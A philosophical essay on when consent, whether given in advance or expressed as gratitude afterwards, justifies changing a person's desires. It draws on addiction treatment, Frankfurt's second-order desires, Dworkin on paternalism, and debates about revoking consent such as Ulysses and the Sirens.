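# Consent to having one's desires changed: requests in advance and thanks afterwards

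## What does a person ask for when they ask to want something less?

Moral philosophers and medical ethicists study consent to having one's desires changed. The subject covers interventions meant to change what a person wants, such as addiction treatment, some psychiatric care, and much of child-rearing. Some people ask for such a change, while others receive it without asking, from someone who expects them to be thankful later. Consent usually makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong someone, as when a patient agrees to surgery. A change of desire complicates this because the same person wants different things before and after.

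A drinker says to a friend, "Help me stop wanting to drink." The friend is willing to help but doesn't yet know how. The request could mean at least five things.

1. *Keep me from drinking.* The friend locks the cupboard, holds the car keys, refuses to pour. The drinker's wants stay exactly as they were. The friend needs permission to get in the drinker's way, probably at a moment when the drinker would like them out of it.

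2. *Help me resist the craving.* The craving stays and the drinker gets better at not acting on it. *Savulescu and Foddy*, a commentary on those two philosophers' account of addiction, separates suppressing a desire, modifying it and distracting oneself from it; suppression and distraction belong under this reading. The drinker does most of the work. The friend needs little more than an invitation to sit with them on a bad evening.

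3. *Weaken the craving.* Now the target is the desire itself. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors and so makes drinking less rewarding, according to The Carlat Report's *How to Choose the Right Medications for Alcohol Use Disorder*, which lists it as the first choice for most patients. This takes a prescriber, and it takes medical consent to a drug, to its side effects (mainly a passing nausea) and to enjoying a drink less.

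4. *Remove the craving.* The drinker wants no pull at all. Permission for this has to cover a loss that the drinker may not feel as one afterwards, since a person with no craving for wine has that much less reason to want the craving back.

5. *Change how much I value drinking.* Someone can lose every craving and still count a long dinner with wine among the best things in life. Someone else can crave gin hourly and think it worthless. Argument, therapy, new company or a religious conversion might alter the valuing. Whoever sets out to alter it needs permission to work on the standards by which the drinker will later judge the help.

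Drugs can also reduce heavy drinking without removing the craving. People who want to lose the craving now have hopes for semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic. *Ozempic-Like Drugs Could Have a Surprising Effect on Alcohol Cravings* (Öz, 2026) describes reports from people on such drugs who barely want a drink they would normally enjoy. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a randomized trial that missed its main target because participants did not drink less often. They did have fewer heavy drinking days and fewer alcohol-related problems, but the cravings that researchers measured in the laboratory did not disappear. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco were still testing the effect on cravings in autumn 2026, according to UCSF Magazine's *Can the Latest Weight-Loss Drugs Curb Other Cravings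 Too?* A drinker who had asked for fewer bad nights might be content with the trial's result, but it would not fulfill a request to lose the craving.

Clinicians already have to clarify some of what a patient is asking for. The Partnership to End Addiction, an American non-profit, advises that patient and provider agree on a goal, usually stopping or cutting back, before any prescription, because the goal affects the choice of medicine. A friend has no such routine and could easily interpret the drinker's request in whichever way seems most thorough.

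### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire for something other than a desire, such as wanting a drink. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a drink. Richard Holton illustrates the difference with two addicts in his lecture notes for MIT OpenCourseWare. Both crave the drug, but one wants not to want it and finds the craving too strong, while the other is indifferent to being an addict. The example comes from Harry Frankfurt, who built a theory of free will on that contrast.

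Only some of the five readings involve a second-order desire, which is a desire about a desire. A person who has to drive in the morning may ask a friend to keep them from drinking tonight and still be happy to be someone who likes a drink. Asking for a weaker craving, or for none, expresses a second-order desire. A person can have that desire without valuing wine any less. For example, they may want to want wine less because it is expensive.

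### Consent, and what people mistake for it

The consent at issue is permissive consent, which "releases people from duties" (Dougherty 2021, *Consent*). Neil Manson's *Permissive consent* states the background rule generally, that one person may not do a certain thing unless another person consents. The permission covers only that person and that act. Manson points out that a train passenger who lets a stranger take the next seat has not given a different stranger permission to sit there, or given the first one permission to borrow the newspaper. By the same reasoning, a drinker who lets someone lock a cupboard has not given them permission to crush naltrexone into the drinker's coffee, though both might count as "help".

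Consent can also be given at different times. If the drinker tells the friend on Monday to lock the cupboard on Friday night, that is prior consent, and it leaves time for a change of mind. If the drinker says "go on, lock it" on Friday, that is present consent, while demanding the key is present dissent. Subsequent consent would be permission that the drinker gives on Saturday for what the friend did on Friday. Some philosophers think this notion makes no sense, because permission can't be given for something already done, but Rosemary Carter and Eric Chwang have defended it. If the drinker is simply glad on Saturday that the friend locked the cupboard, that is later endorsement, which may fall short of consent.

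Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would have given if asked under stated conditions, such as being sober and well informed, so it has no date. Whether someone counts as consenting depends heavily on who sets those conditions. Gerald Dworkin, a philosopher who relies on the idea himself, concedes in *Paternalism* (1972) that a dispute about what rational people would accept can really be a dispute about values.

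Wishing for something is different from consenting to it. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, imagines a diner who wants to eat healthily and plans to ask a companion to step in if the diner orders something unhealthy. The companion knows this and interrupts when the diner orders french fries, before the diner has made the request. Weltman thinks the interruption is probably wrong even though it is what the diner wanted. If he is right, a friend who overhears the drinker's wish to be rid of the craving has learned something useful but does not have permission to remove it.

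Asking someone to do something, unlike merely wishing they would, ordinarily amounts to consenting to it. But a person can also consent without asking. Weltman's diner could say: I'm not asking you to do this, but I consent to your overriding my orders if you ever feel like it. The companion would then have permission without having been asked. Philosophers disagree about what the asking adds. James Lewis, in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, treats a request as giving the hearer a reason to act that leaves them some discretion. Weltman thinks a request only reveals reasons that exist anyway, chiefly that the speaker wants the thing done, and that any permission comes from the consent it contains.

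People can be grateful for the result of an act they didn't consent to. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) describes a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river, when neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of how things turned out and still demand payment for the ruined belongings. People can also consent to something without being glad about it. Someone may agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing they were at their own, and a drinker may agree to take naltrexone with similar reluctance.

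### Paternalism and the parents' wager

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good and without their agreement. Dworkin's rough definition of 1972 left out agreement and mentioned only interference with someone's liberty of action for reasons to do with their welfare, happiness, needs or values. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* he sets three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the agent does it without that person's consent, and the agent does it only because they believe it will do the person good. If a drinker asks a friend on Monday to keep the cupboard locked, and the friend still keeps it locked on Friday, the friend's act fits the 1972 definition. It fits the later one only if Monday's consent no longer counts.

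Dworkin notes that acting without a person's consent is broader than acting against their refusal, since the person may not know what is happening. Secretly putting naltrexone in a drinker's coffee is an example. It fits awkwardly with the older definition of paternalism as limiting a person's liberty, because the drinker is still free to drink. *Internal and External Paternalism* addresses this by also counting interference with a person's decision-making, and any discussion of changing desires needs something like that extension.

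Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who would interfere only with a person's choice of means, from strong paternalists, who would interfere with mistaken ends as well. If the drinker has resolved to stop and keeps failing, an uninvited friend who locks the cupboard interferes with means, while one who tries to change how much the drinker values drinking interferes with ends. In the 1972 essay, Dworkin finds no theoretical problem in coercing a smoker who knows the facts, wishes to stop and lacks the willpower, because the coercion only helps the smoker reach a goal they already have. He adds a practical problem, that only some smokers have that wish. If Weltman is right about the french fries, Dworkin's conclusion seems too hasty, because the smoker's wish to stop is a reason to offer help but not yet permission to use force.

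The debate about later thanks begins with a passage in the same essay. Dworkin says parents may restrict their children because children lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities that fully rational decisions require. A small child, for example, finds it very hard to put off a pleasure. But he sees a moral limit on this power. Parental paternalism is "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. He calls the idea "future-oriented consent", emphasizing what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

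Dworkin applied the idea of "future-oriented consent" only to children. He offered it as a limit on a power that parents already have, not as a licence for anyone who can predict gratitude. In the next paragraph he warns against arguing that adults share children's deficiencies, so that overriding them is really doing their will. He would rather call it interference. He comes close to betting on later approval again in his example of a driver who finds seat belts too much bother and who, after a bad crash, would admit that the bother was not so great. Even there, he asks what rational people would agree to in advance. Chwang considers the restriction to parents unnecessary. He also observes that Dworkin's word is "welcome", and that welcoming a thing is different from consenting to it. That seems right, and it makes "future-oriented consent" a misleading name, since the parents are betting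 on later endorsement.

### Who is able to ask

A request counts as consent only if the person making it is able to consent. The most developed account of this ability comes from medicine, where it is called decision-making capacity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland describe four abilities that nearly all theorists accept as necessary. The person must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant facts, appreciate that those facts apply to their own life, and reason from them to a decision. People outside the field tend to overlook appreciation. Hawkins and Charland describe an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who understands her surgeons' warning that she may die without an amputation but does not believe it applies to her. She can repeat the warning, yet she goes on talking about what she will do once her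 feet have healed.

For a drinker considering naltrexone, understanding means knowing that the drug makes alcohol less rewarding. Appreciation means believing that this will change their own Friday evenings. Reasoning means being able to weigh that change against the alternatives, such as locking the alcohol away.

Clinicians assess capacity for a particular decision, at a particular time and in a particular setting. The drinker may have capacity on Monday morning but lack it on Friday after a bottle of wine, or have the capacity to hand over the car keys but not to enroll in a drug trial. A doctor cannot infer from a diagnosis of "alcohol use disorder" that the patient's request is void. An unusual choice doesn't settle the matter either, because the usual test concerns how the person reaches the decision. The abilities being assessed come in degrees, but the verdict has to be yes or no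 because someone must have the final say.

A friend, a doctor or anyone else who changes what the drinker wants can then offer two justifications. The first is that the drinker had the capacity to ask for this change and did ask for it. The second is that the drinker did not ask, but is glad now or will be. The request is a weak justification because it comes from someone who still has the craving, may never have lived without it, and may take the request back when the time comes. Thanks afterwards are weak too, because the intervention has already altered the wants of the person giving them.

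## Why might a desire about one's own desires carry more authority?

A drinker who asks to lose a craving opposes one of their own desires. It is natural to think a friend should support the request, because the wish to lose the craving seems more the drinker's own than the craving does. Much of the philosophical support for that thought comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, not about when to help people, so anyone who wants an argument for helping has to develop it from his ideas.

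### Three addicts

In Frankfurt's usage, a person's will is the desire that moves them to act, or would move them if they acted. Someone can have a second-order desire without wanting their will to be different. His example is a physician who treats addicts and would like to know what craving the drug is like. The physician wants to feel the craving but doesn't want to take the drug, and might sensibly make sure that he couldn't.

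A second-order volition is more demanding because it means wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves you. You can want this only for a desire you already have. A drinker with no wish to stay sober can't want that wish to move them.

Frankfurt describes three addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition, which is that he wants the desire to refrain to prevail. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins, though he can be clever about getting the drug. Frankfurt calls any creature without second-order volitions a wanton, including very young children and all non-human animals. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

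Suppose a friend has a cure for addiction. Giving it to the unwilling addict would let him have the will he wants, but slipping it to the willing addict would take away a desire he has made his own. Frankfurt's theory doesn't settle whether to give it to the wanton. The cure might be good for his health, but nobody could defend it as giving him the will he wanted.

According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict identifies himself with one of his desires and withdraws from the other. That is why he can sensibly say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own, although in a literal sense both desires are his. Applied to the drinker, the argument for helping would go like this:

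1. The drinker wants the desire to stay sober, and not the craving, to be what moves them.
2. By forming that volition, the drinker identifies with the desire to stay sober and withdraws from the craving.
3. A desire from which a person has withdrawn is not fully theirs, and when it wins, it defeats them.
4. Freeing a person from something that keeps defeating them serves that person.
5. So helping to remove the craving serves the drinker.

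The most extreme illustration of the third premise comes from Frankfurt's *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), which imagines a father who has a sudden, inexplicable desire to shoot the son he loves. Frankfurt denies that the desire gives the father any reason to shoot, even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. It gives him only the problem of what to do about the desire. If a craving for gin were like that, the drinker would lose nothing by having it removed.

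Most cravings for gin are not like that, since people who want to stop drinking can usually say what they enjoy about it. The argument's first premise also doesn't fully support its conclusion. The drinker's volition is about which desire they act on, so resisting the craving every Friday would satisfy it completely. Some people might even prefer to keep feeling the craving and resisting it. The argument therefore supports removal only if the drinker also wants the craving gone. Even then, showing that removal would serve the drinker doesn't establish that they have permitted it.

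### Is it just one more desire?

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) attacks the second premise by pointing out that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so adding one to an inner conflict just increases the number of competing desires. A drinker could want to want wine less but not care whether that wish prevails. If, before the wish counts as the drinker's own, a third-order desire must back it, that desire will need backing too, and so on without end.

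Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He argued in 1971 that a person can identify decisively with a desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to consider still higher-order desires doesn't explain what is special about the level where one stopped.

Watson thinks the authority comes from a person's values rather than from their second-order desires. People deciding what to do mostly ask which course of action is worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. Someone who concludes that sobriety is worth more than wine will, for the same reasons, want the desire for sobriety to win, so the second-order desire is a by-product of that judgment. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make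 for a good and defensible life. A person can desire something without valuing it at all, as when a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath.

If Watson is right, the friend should ask the drinker why they want to want alcohol less. An answer like "Because I don't remember putting my children to bed" shows something the drinker values, while "I just do" doesn't answer Watson's objection. His account also explains why losing an appetite can be a loss. We value eating partly because we get hungry, and most of us would be sorry to lose our hunger and live on bland capsules. A drinker who loves a long dinner with wine could judge that, on balance, the craving should go, and still be giving up something they value.

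Frankfurt returned to the problem in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, where he compares the person to someone checking a sum, who may stop without being arbitrary once they are confident that further checks would give the same answer. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that Frankfurt's later ideas end the regress but argues that they don't give sufficient grounds for personhood.

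The comparison with arithmetic seems to answer the charge of arbitrariness, at least for people who have stopped wondering, but many drinkers haven't. Frankfurt acknowledged in his 1971 essay that second-order desires can also conflict, and that someone who can't resolve such a conflict may have no second-order volition. A drinker who wants the craving gone on Monday mornings but is rather fond of it by Thursday has not yet formed a settled preference that the friend could support.

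Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted when they act on a desire they want to act on, with no conflict at any higher level. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticizes this ideal, arguing that treating a harmonious self as the healthy one has substantial drawbacks. A bigger difficulty for requests to change a desire is that Frankfurt describes this unity as "purely structural", meaning that it implies nothing about what the person wants. How the unity came about doesn't matter either, since he thinks blind chance could produce it. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he considers a willing addict whom somebody else deliberately made an addict, and he holds that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

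A helper might remove a drinker's craving uninvited, along with any wish to have the craving back. The drinker could then be a wholehearted teetotaller with, on Frankfurt's account, all the freedom of will that anyone can have. His theory describes whether a person's desires are in order at a given time, but it does not address who was entitled to put them in order.

Michael Bratman looks for the authority in a person's intentions, which last longer than desires. According to a review of his book *Structures of Agency*, he reasons that intentions help to make someone the same person over time, so when intentions control desires, the person is in control. But people form some intentions out of weakness and feel alienated from what they then do, so Bratman relies on what he calls self-governing policies. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that some of a person's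 policies are about how much weight to give things when deciding. A drinker might have the policy of never counting "I feel like one" as a reason to have a drink on a work night.

I think this is a better reply to Watson than decisiveness is.

A policy about one's desires settles how competing desires should count, so it isn't just another desire competing with them. It also persists over time and has to be consistent with the person's other policies. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, treats such rational demands as central to the role of these policies.

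Bratman also separates governing oneself from merely managing oneself. Ulysses, tied to the mast so that he can't steer toward the sirens, manages himself but does not govern himself while they sing. A locked cupboard works like the mast when someone else holds the key. A weaker craving could be better in this respect, since the drinker could then follow their own policy on Friday without that help, although people can keep a bad policy for decades.

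### When the second-order desire is the mistake

Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, and that these need not rest on any particular kind of basis. The argument for helping someone change their desires to fit such a volition looks much weaker when the volition is bad.

Shame is a common source of bad desires about one's own desires. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work. Unlike a celibate who sees some value in sex but more in abstinence, this man sees no value in sex. He has withdrawn from his desire as fully as Frankfurt's account requires. Psychiatry once based a diagnosis on a similar wish. The American Psychiatric Association's 1980 manual no longer listed homosexuality as a disorder, but it kept a category for people who were distressed by their homosexual arousal and wanted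 to be heterosexual. The association dropped that category in 1987.

Watson's partial answer is that an aversion left over from someone's upbringing is not one of their values if their own judgment rejects it. That helps a man who feels guilty about sex and thinks the guilt is silly, but not the man who sincerely believes the devil has a part in sex.

It can be hard for an observer to tell whether someone rejects a desire out of shame or good sense. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, describes a friend, Mary, who is close to diabetic and regrets having taken a second helping of chocolate mousse. She believes her preference for abstaining expresses who she really is. Hausman thinks she is right to regret the mousse, but he allows that she might be wrong about herself and could be "a repressed epicure who has not yet shaken off an ascetic upbringing."

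Someone with anorexia may be hungry, hate the hunger and want above all to stop wanting food. Her desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, with hunger in place of the craving for a drug. If she asked a friend for appetite suppressants, the first two premises would hold, and helping her could kill her. Bratman's appeal to policies doesn't settle the matter, because her rules about eating may be the most stable policies she has. Watson's requirement that values survive without self-deception gives more reason to discount her wish if she falsely believes she is fat, but she might know exactly how thin she is and prize it. A doctor could still doubt whether she appreciates that starvation may kill her in particular, but that doubt is about her decision-making capacity and would arise whether her desire was first-order or second-order.

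In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to show that the desire a person disowns can be the better one. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery but believes this is wrong, because he grew up thinking of Jim as someone's property. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting runaways, he can't do it. He blames this on weakness. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he doesn't recognize it as a reason. If Huck had asked someone to cure him of his sympathy for Jim, the request would have matched his considered principles, but granting it would have been terrible for Jim.

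A defender of Frankfurt could reply that Huck never sides wholeheartedly with his conscience. Soon afterwards he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest, which is close to a wanton's outlook. That may be a fair reading of the novel. But even if a more resolute Huck felt the same sympathy and was more firmly committed to getting rid of it, his sympathy would still be the better guide.

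These cases challenge the fourth premise most. A person can oppose one of their own desires and be worse off, or act worse, if they overcome it. One repair would be to count only second-order desires that rest on true beliefs and good reasons. A desire's authority would then come mostly from those reasons, and a friend who assessed them would be judging the drinker's ends. That judgment is less troubling when it leads the friend to refuse help than when it leads them to impose a change. Declining to suppress someone's hunger doesn't alter what they want, whereas "correcting" their shame without asking would.

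### How many people have a settled wish to change?

The argument so far assumes that people who say they would like healthier desires have a stable wish for them. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that this is common. His paper *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) responds to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend "nudges", changes to how choices are presented that steer people without removing options. Thaler and Sunstein say that their nudges make people better off by those people's own judgement.

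Sugden accepts that some people fit this description, such as the dinner guests who thanked Thaler at once when he took away a bowl of cashews they were finishing too fast. He doubts that it fits people like Jane, an imaginary cafeteria customer who is overweight, knows what dieticians advise and usually chooses the cake. He drafts a questionnaire that offers her possible explanations. One is that she always resolves to avoid cake and can't resist it. Others are that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that she will eat better in a few years, or that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives. Sugden guesses that most people would choose one of these others, which don't admit to any failure of self-control. Jane might even say that she does make resolutions but doesn't believe in being obsessive about them. In that case, he argues, nobody is entitled to say that eating cake goes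 against her own judgment.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that self-control problems are widespread and that people recognize them. He describes Joan, a student who drinks a lot, doesn't enjoy it much and says she would like to cut back. Her university tells students, accurately, that four out of five of them drink twice a month or less. Joan drinks less and is glad. Sunstein treats her as a planner with second-order preferences struggling with a doer with first-order ones, and the university's nudge helps the planner. He also asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they had any issue of self-control. Seventy percent agreed (55 percent "somewhat" and 15 percent "strongly") and 22 percent disagreed.

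Only about one respondent in seven agreed strongly. In his rejoinder, Sugden objects that asking about any issue of self-control, "large or small", makes the question very easy to agree with. He adds that its opening words, "Many people believe", also encourage agreement. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as the "panic buttons" that let online gamblers lock their own accounts. He cites a news report that users of one British betting firm, which had 2.7 million online users, locked about 3,000 accounts a week this way. That is roughly one user in 900 each week.

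We can't conclude much from either number. Many gamblers have no problem to restrain, and some of those with the worst problems may never press the button. Sunstein's survey does suggest that Sugden underestimated how readily people admit to trouble with self-control. But someone who admits to such trouble may not want a particular desire changed, let alone ask somebody to change it. Even Joan has said only that she wants to drink less. She hasn't said whether she wants to get less enjoyment from drinking, or whether she would like the university's help.

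The wish may also not be settled. Hausman stresses the finding from behavioral economics that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. The same could be true of second-order desires. A drinker may sincerely want to be rid of the craving while at the doctor's office and feel no such wish at a wedding. The friend can check how settled the wish is by asking more than once, in different places and moods. If the answer stays the same, the drinker probably has something like one of Bratman's policies.

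### What the second-order desire adds

A patient's consent can give a doctor permission to change a desire even when the patient has hardly any second-order desire for the change. For example, a man who is happy with his craving for beer might agree to take naltrexone only because his wife asked him to.

A second-order desire gives us a reason to think the change would be a success by the person's own standards. A doctor treating someone who hates their craving is helping with a project the patient already has, and can ask the patient what would count as finishing it. A doctor treating the man who takes the drug for his wife has less guidance, and should probably check whether he minds enjoying beer less. But a second-order desire can't show that the project is good, or that the person will still have it once the treatment begins.

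## Does consent given in advance hold if the person later objects?

In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive it. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he asks them to let him go, then plugs their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he asks them to let him go, and they leave him tied.

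In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students about this scene: "how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?" One answer is that the song has driven Ulysses mad, so his later orders don't count. That answer helps less when a drinker asks a friend on Monday to keep the cupboard locked on Friday, because a person can be sane and still want a drink on Friday.

### Why can people take back consent but not a promise?

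Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, describes a man called Alfred who has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always does this, and that he will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. Dougherty asks why Alfred can withdraw his consent just by saying so, when he couldn't withdraw a promise to help the friend move house that way.

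He wants to explain the principle that, outside binding contracts, we must respect a person's well-formed present dissent even if they gave well-formed consent earlier. Dissent is well-formed when the person is in a suitable state of mind, so Ulysses's dissent is not well-formed if the song has made him insane. Other considerations can outweigh the duty to respect dissent. For example, someone running from a violent mob may cross a lawn even if its owner has told them to keep off.

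Dougherty rejects several explanations of this principle. One is that people find it awful to have their dissent overridden, but crossing the lawn would be wrong even if the owner were away and saw nothing. Another is that consent always carries the unspoken condition "unless I change my mind", but Alfred could have explicitly ruled out that condition and his friend would still have to put the needle down.

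Respect for autonomy looks more promising, since Alfred should decide what happens to his ear, but this appeal assumes that his present decision takes priority over last week's and doesn't explain why. If the friend acts on the earlier decision, Alfred's own choice still governs what happens to him, and nobody thinks people lose their autonomy when they carry out an intention they formed earlier. The philosopher Jennifer Radden, as Kopeikin reports her view, counts both binding oneself and changing one's mind as central expressions of autonomy. If she is right, the friend can't determine which of Alfred's decisions to honor from respect for autonomy alone.

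Another explanation divides Alfred's life into stages, each with its own moral standing, so last week's Alfred cannot consent for today's Alfred, just as a neighbor cannot. Dougherty thinks this rules out too much. It would forbid giving a willing customer a fashionable tattoo that she will enjoy for years and eventually regret, because her later stage hasn't agreed to it. It would also mean that nobody could bind their later self with a promise, since nobody can make promises on a neighbor's behalf.

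Dougherty's own explanation is that giving priority to present dissent serves our interests better than a rule he calls Initial Consent, under which nobody could withdraw consent once they had given it.

The two rules guard against different mistakes by the person who consents. The freedom to withdraw lets people use what they have learned since they agreed, and Dougherty hopes that people's values tend to improve with experience. A rule against withdrawing would protect their plans if they lost their nerve. People could get some of the benefits of either rule under the other. Under Initial Consent, a cautious person could agree only on condition that they still want the thing on the day. Under the rule we have, Alfred can promise not to back out and add a penalty, such as mowing his enemy's lawn for a year. Both precautions will sometimes fail. A patient who is free to withdraw may get cold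 feet and miss a useful operation. Under Initial Consent, a man who once told his boyfriend that he could come into his home whenever he liked may find him still letting himself in after they have become bitter enemies. Dougherty worries more about the second kind of mistake, but admits that it is hard to estimate by reflection alone how common such mistakes would be.

Dougherty thinks the risk that other people will make mistakes is the decisive reason to let a later refusal override earlier consent. Someone about to touch a person can usually ask whether that person agrees and see what state they are in, but has to rely on memory to establish what the person agreed to last week. In one of his examples, Maria invites Daniel home for sex after several drinks and has changed her mind by the time they arrive. Under the existing rule, her refusal withdraws her consent. Under Initial Consent,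 Daniel could sincerely believe that her invitation had been unconditional, or pretend to believe it and use that as a defense in court. Dougherty also considers weighing all of a person's past and present wishes together, but objects that nobody would know how to do the calculation.

This explanation depends on a broader moral theory that Dougherty doesn't defend, according to which a rule's usefulness gives people reason to follow it. The explanation also allows for exceptions. A landlord can't evict a tenant on a whim, because the lease records what the landlord agreed to and the tenant relies on it. A drinker could likewise write down on Monday what the friend should do on Friday, add that begging should make no difference, and have someone witness it, which would leave little room for mistakes about what the drinker had agreed to. Some psychiatric patients write self-binding directives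 along these lines. Dougherty could reply that the freedom to change one's mind is especially valuable where one's own person is concerned, which is why we are reluctant to hold people to contracts about it. This reply is good when the consent is to surgery, but weaker when it only concerns a cupboard.

Dougherty also points out that people can combine promises with consent. If the drinker promises on Monday not to ask for the key, asking on Friday breaks the promise, but the friend still has to hand it over if the drinker is thinking clearly. According to *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018), people construct their own agency by treating promises as binding, but they also leave themselves fewer choices later.

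### The Subtle Sirens

Dougherty deliberately leaves vague what makes dissent well-formed. One reason is a case that the philosopher Andy Egan presented when he commented on the paper at a conference in 2013. The song of Egan's Subtle Sirens changes what listeners want without driving them mad. They give up their earlier goals and calmly and rationally arrange their lives around hearing more of it. Before hearing the song, Ulysses wants to get home to his wife and son, so he tells his crew not to untie him. Afterwards he tells them, while of sound mind, that he would rather stay with the Sirens.

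Dougherty thinks the crew must let him go, because holding a rational man against his will amounts to kidnapping him, even if he consented earlier. Dougherty sees no morally relevant difference between this Ulysses and Alfred. But the audience voted 27 to 10, in a show of hands, that the crew could permissibly keep Ulysses bound.

A show of hands among 37 people at a philosophy conference is weak evidence, and it didn't record their reasons. Some may have been thinking of Ulysses's wife and son. Others may have voted as they did because the new preference is temporary in Dougherty's version, so Ulysses would soon want to go home again. Keeping him tied up would probably get fewer votes if the change were permanent, because the crew could never untie him without losing him, and would have to imprison a rational man for life to carry out a plan he had given up.

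Of the stories about Ulysses, this one is closest to a request to have a desire changed, because his wants change while his reasoning stays intact. The same can happen to a drinker, who may be sober on Friday and understand everything they understood on Monday, but want the wine more. A treatment for craving also resembles the Sirens' song, because it is meant to change what someone wants without affecting their reasoning. If they object halfway through, or stop objecting, the treatment may be the cause.

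But the audience's verdict on Ulysses doesn't automatically apply to the drinker. The song interrupts a wish to go home that Ulysses has had for years, whereas many drinkers have craved alcohol for longer than they have wanted to stop. So a friend needs to know more than the order of the drinker's request and objection to decide which to trust.

Franklin-Hall (2023) offers a better test in *Binding the Self*. He argues that an earlier instruction can bind a person who later objects only if it better expresses the values they still hold than the objection does. Suppose a drinker asks a friend on Monday to keep the drinks cupboard locked, then demands the key on Friday while still believing that the drink would be a mistake. Monday's request expresses their values better, so the friend may keep the cupboard locked. If the drinker has reconsidered and decided that a long dinner with wine is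 worth the headache, the friend should open it. The drinker might ask for the key in the same words in both cases, so the friend would have to find out why they want it.

### The push at the canyon

In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, Sun (2025) goes further than Dougherty, arguing that people can always revoke consent to what others do to their bodies, even when they aren't thinking clearly. Her main example is a video that went viral in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, ready for a hundred-meter fall on a canyon swing, and can't make herself jump. She repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, that she doesn't want him to push her. He assures her that he won't, then pushes her and laughs. Commenters called him a monster. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day, "If I can't jump, you need to push me." She was glad he had done it.

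Sun thinks Clayton still seriously wronged Jessica, even though she was glad afterwards. She also denies that Jessica's fear made her refusal count for less. Dougherty finds it plausible that a surgeon may carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anesthetic begs him, out of pain and fear, to stop. Sun considers that a violation. She compares it to a case in which a woman agrees to sex knowing she will be afraid, then finds she is too afraid to go through with it. If her partner carries on, he rapes her, and the wrong seems worse the more terrified she is. Sun argues that pain and fear are legitimate reasons for revoking consent, and that people tend to underestimate them when they are calm.

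One of Sun's arguments is that people need to know more before they agree to something when the stakes are higher, and giving up the right to change one's mind raises the stakes, as when someone buys a sweater from a shop that doesn't accept returns. Jessica could watch dozens of videos of canyon swings and still not know how she would feel at the edge. Sun compares her to someone who tries on a dress and agrees to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year's time. They may know everything about the dress, but by then they might be pregnant or no longer like the style. In Sun's view, the earlier consent still gives permission until the person revokes it.

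Sun's argument has less force when the person has been through the experience before. A drinker who has broken the same resolution on many Fridays knows how Friday will feel, and that may be why they are asking for help. But they may not know what living without the craving is like. The argument is therefore stronger against irrevocable consent to removing a craving than against irrevocable consent to having the alcohol locked in a cupboard.

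Sun also argues that nobody has the authority to stop their future self from protecting their body. She distinguishes autonomy, which favors what a person endorses when calm, from bodily integrity, which concerns how a person experiences their body at a particular moment. Following the legal scholars Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall, she describes bodily integrity as the point where someone's subjective experience meets the rest of the world. If consent protected only autonomy, Jessica's calm instruction would override her terrified refusal. Sun thinks consent also protects bodily integrity, so the refusal counts even if fear overwhelmed Jessica's judgment.

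Autonomy and bodily integrity can conflict. Sun imagines someone who, while well, tells their family that they would want medical help if they were ever on the brink of suicide, even if that meant being committed to a hospital against their will. During a breakdown, the person begs the family not to commit them. The doctors have to lock the person in a room alone, where the pleading continues. Sun thinks the family and the doctors act rightly and don't violate the person's autonomy. But they infringe the person's bodily integrity without consent, and she thinks the guilt they are likely to feel is a fitting response.

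Although she holds that consent is always revocable, she thinks others may sometimes override a refusal. They can't then claim to have consent, so in the hospital case, the danger to the person's life has to justify what they do.

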